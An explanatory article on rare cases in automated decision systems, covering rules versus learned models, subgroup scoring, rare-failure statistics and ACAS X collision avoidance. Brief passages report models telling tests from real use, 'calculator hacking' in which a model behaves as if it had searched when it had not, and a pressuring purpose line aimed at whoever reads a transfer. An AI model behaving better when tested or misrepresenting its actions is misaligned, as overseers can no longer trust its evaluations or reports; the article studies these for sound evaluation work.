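# Rare cases in automated decision systems: rules, learned models and the price of efficiency

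## Rules, learned models and the argument about rare cases

Automated decision systems are computer programs that decide individual cases, such as whether to release a bank transfer, pay a benefit or clear a chest X-ray as normal, with little or no human attention to each one. Organisations use them where cases are numerous and mostly alike. Designers have long disagreed about how to handle the unusual cases. Some hold that explicit rules handle them better than models trained on data, and that systems built for speed tend to miss them. Others think rules are weakest on unusual cases.

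A payment check supports both sides of the argument. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with rules, describes a payment desk that can release, hold or block a transfer. Its rules block any payee on a list of blocked accounts, hold any amount above 5,000 and release everything else. They release a transfer of 1,200 for catering at an alumni evening, and most transfers at a real desk would look much like it. Another transfer, for 8,400, has a purpose line that contains an urgent request to pay today without calling back, citing a chief executive's approval by phone. The rules hold it only because of the amount. They would have released it at 4,800, since no rule tests the purpose line. A language model can process that line and detect the pressure in it, but such a model also misses limits and sometimes lets a fraud through.

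The payment desk uses a *rule-based method*, meaning that its decisions follow from explicit conditions a person can read and check, whether someone wrote them by hand or a computer stored them as an exact table. *Advanced fraud detection using machine learning models* (2025) lists typical conditions for payments: a fixed threshold (flag anything over $1,000), a speed limit (more than five transactions in one minute) and a list of known fraudulent merchants. *SAT-BO* (2025), a paper on finding holes in such rules, splits each rule into a precondition, which picks out the transactions the rule concerns, and a body, which states what must be true of them. A transaction can pass the rule, fail it or not trigger it at all. The system's *default* is what it does when no condition applies, which at the payment desk is to release the payment.

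A *learned model* gets its behaviour from examples. Training adjusts the model's parameters, usually to minimise its average error over them. A *hybrid* combines a learned model with rules. The hybrid version of the payment desk applies the strictest verdict from either source and treats a missing answer from the model as a hold. A hold sends the transfer to a person, which is called a *deferral*. The person is then the *fallback*, the slower or more exact method used when the fast one is not trusted.

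The 4,800 transfer is an *edge case*, meaning that it is rare or outside the conditions the designers had in mind, and needs different treatment from common cases. Cook's *You do not want to be an edge case* (2015) gives the example of twins who could not get driving licences because the licensing office's software could not tell their photographs apart. The *base rate* of a kind of case or outcome is how often it occurs among all cases. Twins have a low base rate, as do people without a middle name or with a very long surname, but the many such kinds together form a *long tail* that makes up a noticeable share of all cases. A *subgroup* is a set of cases that share a feature relevant to the decision, whether or not anyone has labelled it. In medical imaging, for example, the label "lung cancer" covers both solid and subsolid tumours, which look different (*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically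 Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, 2019).

*Coverage* here means the share of cases that a component decides itself instead of passing on, and *scope* means the kinds of case that a system treats correctly, however often they occur. A desk that decides 99% of transfers without a clerk has a coverage of 99%. If that 99% includes transfers made under pressure, and the desk releases them, those transfers are outside its scope. The literature uses "coverage" for both. Handschuh and colleagues use it for the share of cases decided. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), a paper on money mules (people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money), uses it for the reach of detection when it describes analysts who tighten one rule and must loosen another to maintain coverage.

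### The argument for rules

The argument starts from what training rewards. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) writes the average loss of a model *h* as a sum over subgroups *G*:

$$R(h) = \sum_G \pi_G R_G(h)$$

Here π is the base rate of the subgroup and R with the subscript *G* is the average loss inside it. If a wrong decision counts as 1 and a right one as 0, the sum is the error rate. Suppose a subgroup makes up 0.1% of cases and the model decides all of them wrongly. The subgroup then adds 0.001 × 1, or 0.1 percentage points, to the error rate. If the model is right about everything else, its accuracy is 99.9%. Over a million transfers, it makes 1,000 wrong decisions, all on the same kind of transfer.

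Training can even favor this outcome. Suppose a model can cut its error on the other 99.9% of cases from 1.0% to 0.8% by giving up on the rare subgroup altogether. The improvement on common cases lowers the average error by about 0.2 points, while the failures on rare cases raise it by at most 0.1, so the average error falls. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation* proves the general result that if a model has the lowest average loss in its family, any other model in the family with different subgroup losses does worse on at least one subgroup. Otherwise, the other model would do no worse on any subgroup and better on at least one, which would make its average loss lower. So within a fixed family, improving on that model's results for the rare subgroup means doing worse on another subgroup. The proof covers only models in that family, and a larger model or more data may improve every subgroup at once.

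Rare cases also leave few examples to learn from. *Tail-aware N-version Machine Learning Models for Reliable API Recommendation* (2026), on software that suggests library functions to programmers, gives both reasons for lower accuracy on seldom-used functions, which it defines as those making up the less common half of all use. The drop in accuracy can be large. In *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of diagnosis in rare diseases, eight small open models ranked the correct disease first in about 40% of the less rare cases and in 5% or fewer of the ultra-rare ones. The drop is smaller, a factor of between two and six, when results are averaged by disease instead of by case. A much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did considerably better on the ultra-rare cases but left most of the gap, reaching 18.6%, or 22.4% with step-by-step reasoning switched on.

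A rule does not depend on frequency in this way. The blocked-account rule gives the same verdict whether its condition holds every hour or once in ten years. *Transparent and Controllable Recommendation Filtering via Multimodal Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) gives some evidence of how much rarely used rules can contribute. It examined a filter that lets people state what they do not want to see in their feeds. The filter's 5,103 blocks came from 746 user-generated rules, about 37.5% of which fired exactly once. The same records made mistakes easy to trace. Users filed 18 appeals against one rule, covering about 43% of its blocks, so a developer knew to check that rule.

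People can also write a rule without having many examples. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, by Compton, Preston and colleagues, uses a method called Ripple Down Rules, in which an expert adds a rule only after the system has decided a case wrongly. The expert picks features that separate the new case from stored cases the system already gets right, and the software rejects any rule that would change the conclusion for a stored case. One wrong decision is enough to produce the correction, and a large pathology system grew this way while in routine use.

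The last step of the argument concerns the *efficient pipeline*, a chain of processing steps that designers build to settle most cases with little computation, using a small model, a shortcut formula or an early filter. Suppose a busy payment desk adds a filter that releases any transfer under 2,000 without calling the language model. The filter does no harm with the catering invoice, whose purpose line never mattered, but it also releases a fraudulent transfer of 1,900 whose purpose line was the only evidence of fraud, and no later step can recover that evidence. By default, the system then records the transfer as an ordinary release. This is a *silent failure*, a wrong or missing decision that the system reports as normal, so nobody is prompted to check it.

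*FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the infrastructure that serves language models, observes that silent failures tend to persist because nothing flags them, whereas engineers fix those that monitoring catches. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), 19 of 36 publicly documented AI incidents (53%) had set off no monitoring alert; people found them through audits, manual reviews or user complaints. The true share could well be higher, because such collections include only failures that were eventually discovered, as *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) notes of its own. The 53% covers AI incidents in general, however, and gives little indication of how many involved rare cases, which require separate statistical methods to count.

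Cook adds that software that fails routinely has to come with a human override. As the software improves for most people, the override looks less necessary, and life can get harder for those with unusual cases even as the average outcome gets better.

### The argument against rules

A rule can apply only if someone has thought to write it. Handschuh and colleagues, who favour hybrids, repeat the warning from earlier work that a rule safeguard around a model covers only the failures its designers foresaw. The twins met this problem in a licensing office. Compton and colleagues retell a medical version, perhaps apocryphal, in which an expert system infers from laboratory results that a man is pregnant because nobody had entered the fact that only women become pregnant. Expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge in explicit form, were the main commercial use of rules in the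 1980s, and people who built them did not recommend them for unusual problems. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, judged the technology suitable for tasks that are "fairly routine and mundane, not exotic and rare", because a problem that comes up once every six months supplies few test cases, and those probably have little in common. This is close to the complaint about learned models, but it applies to the people who write the rules.

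Compton and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by having the system issue a warning whenever a case contained a value outside the range seen in earlier cases that followed the same path through the rules. When they rebuilt 600 rules of a medical system by hand, the warnings caught every error, but about 40% of cases triggered unnecessary warnings. In larger tests with simulated experts, the warnings identified many errors but missed others.

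Rules also depend on facts that a person or a model must first recognise. A rule that holds any transfer whose purpose line contains language pressuring the clerk is easy to write, but it is useless until that language has been recognised as pressure. The rule is then limited by the quality of that judgement. Handschuh and colleagues report a test in which a small open model extracted facts from documents and a rule accepted only those with a word-for-word quotation. The rule rejected so many correct values that accuracy fell to 45%, compared with 60% for the model alone.

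Rule-based systems can also become harder to maintain as they grow. TechTarget's *Choosing between a rule-based vs. machine learning system* warns that added rules can contradict and overlap one another. The best-known expert system, R1 (later XCON), illustrates the problem. It checked and completed customers' orders for computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation. By 1986, according to Bobrow and colleagues, it had grown from about 700 rules to about 3,500, with over 50 person-years of work, and it configured more than 97% of orders for one family of machines. Engineers sometimes had to redesign whole sets of rules because new ones interacted with old ones. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) put the total at 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. Performance was still satisfactory, but the system was getting harder to change.

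A learned model may generalise to cases that nobody listed. TechTarget gives the example of a rule that suspends a credit card on any foreign purchase, where a model trained on the customer's history would allow purchases in Canada by an American who often drives there. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* reports that replacing rules with a learned model raised the yield of money-mule alerts from 61% to over 89%, because the model could combine moderate oddities across hundreds of features while each rule checked only one. But yield covers only the alerts a system raises and leaves out mules who never set one off, so the figure is better evidence about common patterns of fraud than about unheard-of ones.

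There is also a theoretical reason to expect learned models to handle rare cases. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) treats data as a mixture of subgroups with long-tailed frequencies and assumes that a learner may need at least one example of a subgroup before it can predict well there. In a dataset of *n* examples, many subgroups appear exactly once. Some of these are so rare that they will hardly recur, while others have a frequency of around 1/*n*, and a learner cannot tell the two apart from a single example. Because subgroups of the second kind together make up a significant share of the data, the best policy is to memorise every lone example, including outliers. In Feldman's example, there are 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 examples, and the frequency of the *i*-th most common subgroup is proportional to 1/*i*. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their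 subgroup, and a learner that does not fit them does roughly 7 percentage points worse than the best possible.

On this account, a large enough model can do what a table of exceptions does, and perhaps more. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of this work, calls the theory's relevance to more typical datasets unclear. Memorising an example of one subgroup also does not help with a subgroup that has no training examples.

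### Three trade-offs

The following cases from aviation, driving, medicine, business and welfare test both arguments. Distinguishing three trade-offs that are often conflated makes the cases easier to judge.

Even within a single learned model, average accuracy can conflict with accuracy on rare cases, as the arithmetic above shows. One remedy is to change the training objective. *Let Samples Speak* (2025), for instance, aims for the highest accuracy on the worst-served subgroup. Results have been mixed. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) tried a range of such methods on patient subgroups, and none consistently beat ordinary average-loss training. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) found that using a larger model did not reduce accuracy on the worst-served subgroup and sometimes improved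 it.

Larger models cost more to run, so speed and low cost conflict with scope. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) measured this conflict in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* They shrank image classifiers either by pruning, which sets a fraction of the network's weights to zero, or by quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits. They trained 30 networks for each setting and counted how many of the 1,000 image classes shifted significantly in accuracy relative to overall accuracy.

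| Network | Accuracy on all images | Classes significantly affected |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 76.68% | – |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46% | 68 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 |
| 8-bit fixed-point quantization | 76.46% | 119 |

Removing half the weights lowers overall accuracy by less than one point, but accuracy on 170 classes shifts relative to that average. More of these classes gain than lose, but the losses are larger. Feldman's theory predicts something like this, since compression limits what a network can memorise. Part of the damage is less serious than it looks, because some of the affected images are poorly labelled. People who inspected the images on which pruned and unpruned networks disagreed judged the official label wrong or inadequate for about 20% of them, against 9% of other images. Efficiency and learning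 are also separate properties. Every network in the table is a learned model, while the early filter that lost the 1,900 transfer was a rule. How much scope a designer should provide, and when to defer, is partly a calculation of costs.

The real trade-off between rules and learned models is predictability against flexibility. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says that clear rules are more transparent and predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder to manipulate, but that they often fail to anticipate a situation and do harm when followed rigidly. It generally prefers judgment and keeps rules for cases where errors are severe enough that predictability becomes critical, where individual judgment may not be robust, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite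 manipulation. All three conditions apply at a payment desk. Wrongly releasing a transfer loses the whole amount, while wrongly holding one delays it by a day, and the person who wrote the purpose line was trying to persuade whoever read it.

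## How rare failures are measured

A single accuracy figure cannot show whether a payment desk fails on rare transfers. The model described earlier gets one rare kind of transfer wrong every time and scores 99.9%. A model that gets every kind wrong about once in a thousand times has the same score. When a system produces estimates instead of decisions, errors can cancel out in the average. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), a paper on simulated survey respondents, points out that a simulated sample can match a population's average and still be wrong about every subgroup in it.

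### Scores for each subgroup

The obvious remedy is to score each subgroup *G* separately:

$$\text{acc}(G) = \frac{\text{correct decisions in } G}{\text{test cases in } G}$$

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) splits test cases by a yes-or-no feature and by the correct answer, which gives four groups. It then reports the plain average of the four accuracies and the lowest of them. Here is the same calculation for 10,000 invented transfers:

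| Transfers | Number | Decided correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, no pressure in the purpose line | 9,800 | 9,790 | 99.9% |
| Honest, pressure in the purpose line | 150 | 135 | 90% |
| Fraudulent, no pressure | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| Fraudulent, pressure | 20 | 6 | 30% |

Overall accuracy is 99.55%, average accuracy across the four groups is 75%, and worst-subgroup accuracy is 30%. The last two figures do not depend on how common each group is, so high accuracy on the many honest transfers does not conceal failures in a rare group.

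The 30% comes from only 20 transfers, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 12% to 54%. *Consequential Behaviour* similarly notes that a survey subgroup with thirty human respondents cannot support a strong claim in either direction. The worst-subgroup score also tends to be too low when there are many small groups. If a system is 90% accurate on each of 20 subgroups and a tester has 50 cases from each, the lowest score will typically be about 82% by chance alone. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), a collection of image datasets for studying such problems, suggests scoring the three worst groups instead of the single worst. When there were many groups, choosing models by that score almost always gave better results.

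Any bias in the test data carries over into subgroup scores. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) warn in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that these scores may be invalid when the data are unrepresentative, unless the analyst states how the data were selected. A payment desk that investigates only the transfers it holds has this problem, because it has no reliable labels for the transfers it released.

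The scores also cover only the groups that somebody has defined. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) used software to search for groups that nobody had defined, and found some with accuracies from 0.61 to 0.92. Some of that spread may come from differences in how common the disease was in each group, which affects accuracy.

### Base rates and false alarms

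The base rate matters even more for deciding how far to trust an alarm. Take a fraud detector with 99% *sensitivity*, meaning that it flags 99% of frauds, and 99% *specificity*, meaning that it leaves 99% of honest transfers alone. If one transfer in 1,000 is fraudulent, then 100,000 transfers include 100 frauds, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 honest transfers, or 999. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, about 9%, are right. With sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and base rate π, the share of alarms that are right is

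$$\frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)}$$

This share is the detector's *precision*, which doctors call positive predictive value. For very rare conditions, it depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate. *The First Positive* (2022) works through a medical test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If the test never gives a false positive, every positive result is correct. A false-positive rate of 1 in 13,000 cuts the share to 4.9%. Also lowering the sensitivity from 100% to 90% only reduces it to 4.5%.

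Published evaluations often omit precision, the share of flags that are correct. According to *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), the major validation studies of tools that predict violence by defendants awaiting trial typically report the AUC, the probability that a tool ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen other case. They rarely report precision for their "high-risk" flags. The AUC is no substitute, because precision can fall sharply when only the base rate changes, while the AUC stays the same. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) credits this observation to earlier work on unbalanced data.

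Precision is calculated only from the cases a detector flags, so it does not account for the ones it misses. In the example above, the detector misses one fraud, which is among the 98,902 transfers it did not flag. The 99% sensitivity is also an average across all kinds of fraud. If one kind makes up 1% of all fraud, the detector could miss every instance of it and still reach 99%.

### When a test finds no failures

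Often a test of some rare kind of case turns up no failures at all. If each case fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If no failures occur in n independent cases, the failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this *rule of three* to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out a death rate above about 3%, but not one of 2%.

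The first three counts of clean cases below come from *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, and the rest follow from the same formula. The last column shows how many random cases a tester needs if the kind of case being tested occurs once in 1,000.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases of the relevant kind | Random cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 29,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 299,000 |
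| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 3 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 30 million |

A tester who stops after 30,000 random cases will have seen only about 30 of the rare kind. Even if the system handled all 30 correctly, its failure rate on that kind could be nearly 10%. The upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n* when there are no failures in *n* cases, and about 4.7/*n* when there is one.

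The formula assumes that the trials are independent and come from the conditions in which the system will operate. Near-duplicates break the first assumption. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of 52 test scenarios in which only four were distinct. The other 48 were variants of those four that differed only in objects that did not affect how the car should drive. Counting all 52 as separate trials would make the evidence look 13 times as strong as it is.

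Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the same reasoning to safety tests of language models. One common test, AdvBench, has 520 harmful prompts. If an evaluator is trying to tell whether a model's rate of harmful answers is 1% or 0.5%, a clean result, with no harmful answers to any of the prompts, shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14, which is strong evidence. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3. Kaur concludes that benchmarks of this size are good enough for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. For the rarest harms, no feasible number of clean trials would be enough.

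Much larger samples help less than the rule of three suggests, because an audit can miss failures in them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in some 700,000 conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The rule of three would give a bound of 0.0004% for any one kind that never appeared. The team set its detection threshold nearly seven times higher, at about 0.003%, because it assumed that its audit would reliably notice a new kind only after ten occurrences and allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. The team notes that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

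### Kinds of case nobody has seen

The rule of three works for a kind of case that the tester can name. For the rest, testers can use the *Good-Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. It answers a question that naturalists face when they record animals in a new place, namely how likely it is that the next animal will belong to a species not yet on the list. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, use it to judge how well training data cover the conditions a model will meet. If *n* cases include *f*₁ kinds that appear exactly once, then

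$$P(\text{next case is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Suppose an auditor sorts 2,000 transfers into kinds and finds 14 kinds with a single example each. The estimated share of transfers that belong to kinds missing from the sample is 14/2,000, or 0.7%. A desk that handles 10,000 transfers a day should then expect about 70 a day of kinds the auditor never saw.

The formula has a short justification. If we set aside one of the 2,000 transfers, it is new relative to the other 1,999 only if it is the sole example of its kind. If we do this for each transfer in turn, exactly 14 will be new. If the next transfer comes from the same source, it should have about a 14 in 2,000 chance of being new.

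The main assumption is that the cases are independent draws from the stream that the system will face, so the estimate doesn't cover a fraud that someone invents next month. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that no estimator of this probability is reliable for every possible distribution.

How many cases count as rare depends on how finely the auditor divides them into kinds. Pal and colleagues sorted 1,533 short recordings of human movement by activity, which gave 14 kinds. When they sorted the same recordings by activity, sensor tilt and intensity together, they got 78 kinds, and a larger share of the data fell into kinds with few examples. Neither division is the correct one, but a useful division separates cases that need different treatment. That is hard to judge for cases nobody has seen.

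The estimate also gives only a total, so the 0.7% could consist of a few moderately rare kinds or thousands of extremely rare ones. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) constructs upper bounds on the probability of the most common kind not yet seen, which matters more to a tester worried about one large gap.

Developers do not usually fix the sample size in advance. They test for a while, look at the estimate and stop when it is low enough, which makes it likely that they will stop on a lucky run. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the chance of a new kind of failure that stays valid however often the developer looks. The method resembles a series of bets that this chance has dropped below some level. The bettor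 loses money when a new kind of failure appears and wins money when a session passes without one, and large enough winnings count as sufficient evidence that the chance is below that level.

Li and colleagues tested the method on real sessions with AI coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. They drew sessions at random from a fixed pool, so they could compute the true chance of a new kind of failure at every point. This chance fell slowly, from about 15% at the start to below 10% after some 3,000 sessions. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that it was below 10%. Ten percent is a modest target, and the slow progress suggests that agents have many rare kinds of failure. The method treats all failures alike, and Li and colleagues concede that no amount of sampling can bound the expected harm if a failure too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

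### Oversampling, stress tests and exhaustive checks

Random samples contain few rare cases, so testers often collect extra ones and then correct for the oversampling. They multiply each subgroup's failure rate by its base rate and add up the results, as in the earlier formula for average loss.

Suppose a tester checks 1,000 common transfers and 1,000 of a kind that occurs once in 1,000. The system fails on 2 of the common ones and 50 of the rare ones. The raw failure rate is 52 in 2,000, or 2.6%, which is far higher than the desk's overall rate. Weighting each kind by how often it occurs gives 0.999 × 0.2% + 0.001 × 5%, or about 0.2%. The tester also gets a decent estimate of the 5% failure rate on the rare kind, whereas a random sample of 2,000 transfers would have included about two of them.

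Hospital researchers use this method routinely. *The incidence, root-causes, and outcomes of adverse events in surgical units* reviewed 7,926 Dutch patient records and deliberately over-represented patients who had died and patients at university hospitals. The reviewers found 744 adverse events, or more than nine per 100 records. After weighting to correct for this sampling, surgical adverse events occurred in 3.6% of admissions and other adverse events in 2.1%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes the same correction for AI systems whose existing test cases do not match the mix of cases they will meet in use.

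Reweighting requires the base rates, which are often guesses for rare kinds of case. It also becomes unstable when the test heavily underrepresents a kind. If a kind makes up 10% of real cases but only 0.1% of the test, each failure in it counts 100 times. Li and colleagues therefore require an upper limit on the weights, which a tester can guarantee by drawing a fixed share of the sample at random. Reweighting cannot correct for a kind that the test leaves out altogether. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) uses simulations of racing cars and aircraft to estimate how often they crash, and notes that the method can fail in this way.

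When real examples are too scarce to oversample, testers construct them. The interPlan test, for instance, puts driving software into rare traffic scenes. A constructed test can produce in an afternoon rare cases that random sampling would take years to find, and it can yield strong evidence from few trials. In one of Kaur's invented examples, an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so a single failed attack provides about as much evidence of safety as 4,400 clean prompts from a passive benchmark for a one-in-a-thousand harm.

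Constructed tests may not resemble anything the system will meet. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* criticises a well-known driving benchmark, the Carla Leaderboard, for adding up failures from ordinary and extreme scenes without relating the mix of scenes to real traffic. It also notes that a system that passes difficult cases may still fail easier ones.

Williams and colleagues compared two ways of predicting how a new language model will misbehave after release. In the first, they took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply and counted how often it misbehaved. The second was OpenAI's standard test, made up of difficult prompts that earlier models had answered badly. Across three releases, there were 13 instances in which some kind of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release. The replayed conversations predicted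 the direction correctly in 12 of them and the standard test in 7, which is close to chance. Models can also tell many constructed tests from real use, so a model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it classified at least 98.9% of those from each type of standard evaluation as tests, against about 5% of real conversations.

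The replay method was not always accurate. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the prediction. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real environments.

Testers don't need to sample if a system has few enough possible combinations of inputs for a computer to check every one. A rule set with 20 yes-or-no inputs has about a million combinations, which a computer can check in about a second at a million checks per second. With 60 inputs, the same check would take more than 36,000 years. Engineers have exhaustively checked tables of instructions for keeping aircraft apart.

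Larger input spaces require a mixture of proof and sampling. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion by sampling alone takes about three billion runs without a failure. If logical analysis can prove the program correct on all but a small region of its inputs, only that region needs sampling. If one input in a million falls in that region, the failure rate within it has to be below one in a thousand, which takes about 3,000 runs there without a failure to certify.

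This is an advantage for rule-based methods, because explicit conditions are much easier to enumerate and prove things about than the fitted parameters of a learned model. But a proof only shows whether the program matches its specification. The payment desk's original three rules would pass an exhaustive check even though they release the fraudulent 4,800 transfer, because the rules as written allow it.

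### Silent failures in operation

Some failures will get past every test before release, and ordinary monitoring is poor at catching the silent ones. Standard monitors track error messages, response times and uptime. As *Evaluation Blindness* explains, these measures show whether a system answered, and all three can look normal while it gives one group of users wrong answers. Issue trackers and incident reports are also little help because, as *FailureAtlas* notes, they under-represent silent failures.

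The simplest check is to count records. Every record that enters a pipeline should leave it as decided, deferred or rejected, and a shortfall means that the pipeline has dropped some. Designers can also count decisions made by default separately from those that matched a condition. At the payment desk, a sudden rise in default releases might mean that a new kind of transfer has arrived or that a data field is missing.

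Rovai (2026), in *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, describes what happens without such counts. Rovai's program compared two public catalogues of objects in space and reported that they disagreed about whether 932 objects were still in orbit. The correct figure was about 220. The program had a list of status codes that meant an object was gone, and it treated every other code, including those for docking, explosion and collision, as "still in orbit". A version that left objects with unlisted codes unclassified would have found 208 disagreements, all of them genuine. The program had also never loaded one of the catalogue's files, so it wrongly reported 278 objects as missing from that catalogue.

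Two simple checks expose both errors. One requires every status code to belong to a named category, and it flags nine codes that cover 1,099 records. The other compares the files the source publishes with the files the program loaded. Neither tests whether a code is in the right category. Rovai's first correction put the codes for explosion and collision in the wrong category, and it passed the check on codes even though 42 of the 261 remaining disagreements were spurious.

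To find the cases that a system handled wrongly without raising an alarm, someone has to examine a random sample of the cases it did not flag. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, a guide for hospital researchers, cites a Swedish study whose planners expected preventable harm in about 5% of admissions. They calculated that 2,000 records would be enough to measure the rate to within one percentage point. Rarer failures require impractically large samples. The fraud detector described earlier missed one fraud in 98,902 unflagged transfers. At that rate, auditors would have to examine about 300,000 unflagged transfers for a 95% chance of finding even one missed fraud.

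An automatic judge can reduce the number of proper checks needed, but it cannot replace the random sample. The guarantee that Li and colleagues prove holds with an imperfect judge only if every true failure has some chance of a proper check. Otherwise the judge could miss one kind of failure every time, and the data would not show it. In their experiment, combining a judge with random checks cut the number of properly checked sessions from 3,045 to 896 but lengthened the test to 8,943 sessions.

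Running two systems side by side shows where they differ. Engineers often run a new version in *shadow mode*, where it receives live inputs but its outputs have no effect. In *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), which tested upgrades to robot software, shadow running revealed an average of 17 departures from policy per run that isolated tests had missed. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), testers found an error by chance when they tried a second language model to save money. It disagreed with the first on a single item, which turned out to be a wrong translation that the test system had already accepted.

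Agreement between two systems is much weaker evidence than disagreement, because both may have made the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so replacing both systems with better ones may reduce the number of errors but increase the share that comparing them cannot detect.

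Rovai's program had this kind of safeguard. It calculated seven figures in two ways, using different programming languages and data structures. The two results matched for every figure, but three of the figures were wrong. Rovai traces all three to mistakes about what the catalogues meant or contained, which comparing the two calculations could not reveal. For instance, both calculations of the orbit figure were wrong because they used the same list of codes. Rovai then asked three language models to write independent checks of the orbit figure, and 72 of their 75 attempts reproduced the original error. A rule set and a learned model can also share an error. If the model learned from a payment desk's past decisions, it would tend to release whatever the rules had released by default, and both would release the fraudulent 4,800 transfer.

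## Aircraft collision avoidance tables compressed into neural networks

*The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) puts the rate of mid-air collisions for jet transport aircraft at about one in every 100 million flight hours. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 million hours without a collision to show that a new avoidance system does no worse. Engineers therefore have to rely on simulation and proof, and they have applied both to ACAS X, a family of systems that warn pilots or steer drones away from other aircraft. ACAS X takes its decisions from a table so large that researchers have spent a decade trying to replace it with small neural networks. The table holds the intended answer for every state it covers, so researchers can count a network's errors exactly instead of estimating them from a sample.

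### A table that nobody wrote

ACAS X is the successor to TCAS II, which has long been compulsory on large airliners. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes the logic of TCAS II as a large collection of rules. The system projects the paths of both aircraft in a straight line and estimates how soon and how closely the aircraft will pass. If both figures are small, it works out what would happen if the pilot climbed or descended after a five-second delay. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest climb or descent rate that gives enough. Engineers added many special rules and settings to allow for sensor errors, varying pilot responses and encounters with several aircraft at once.

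The rules failed on an edge case over Überlingen, Germany, on 1 July 2002. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew instead followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, and the two aircraft collided. Reversing the second crew's advisory would have prevented the collision, but the logic did not allow for this. Engineers later changed the rules to cover this situation, but Kochenderfer and colleagues argue that making the logic robust in general required a different design.

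The designers of ACAS X do not write the advisories themselves. They describe the problem as a *Markov decision process*, a model with a set of states, a choice of actions in each state, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, and a cost for each step. Here a state is the relative position and motion of two aircraft, and the actions are the possible advisories, including none at all. A near mid-air collision has a very large cost and an advisory a small one, with an extra charge for reversing an earlier advisory. A computer then works out the expected cost of every action in every state:

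$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

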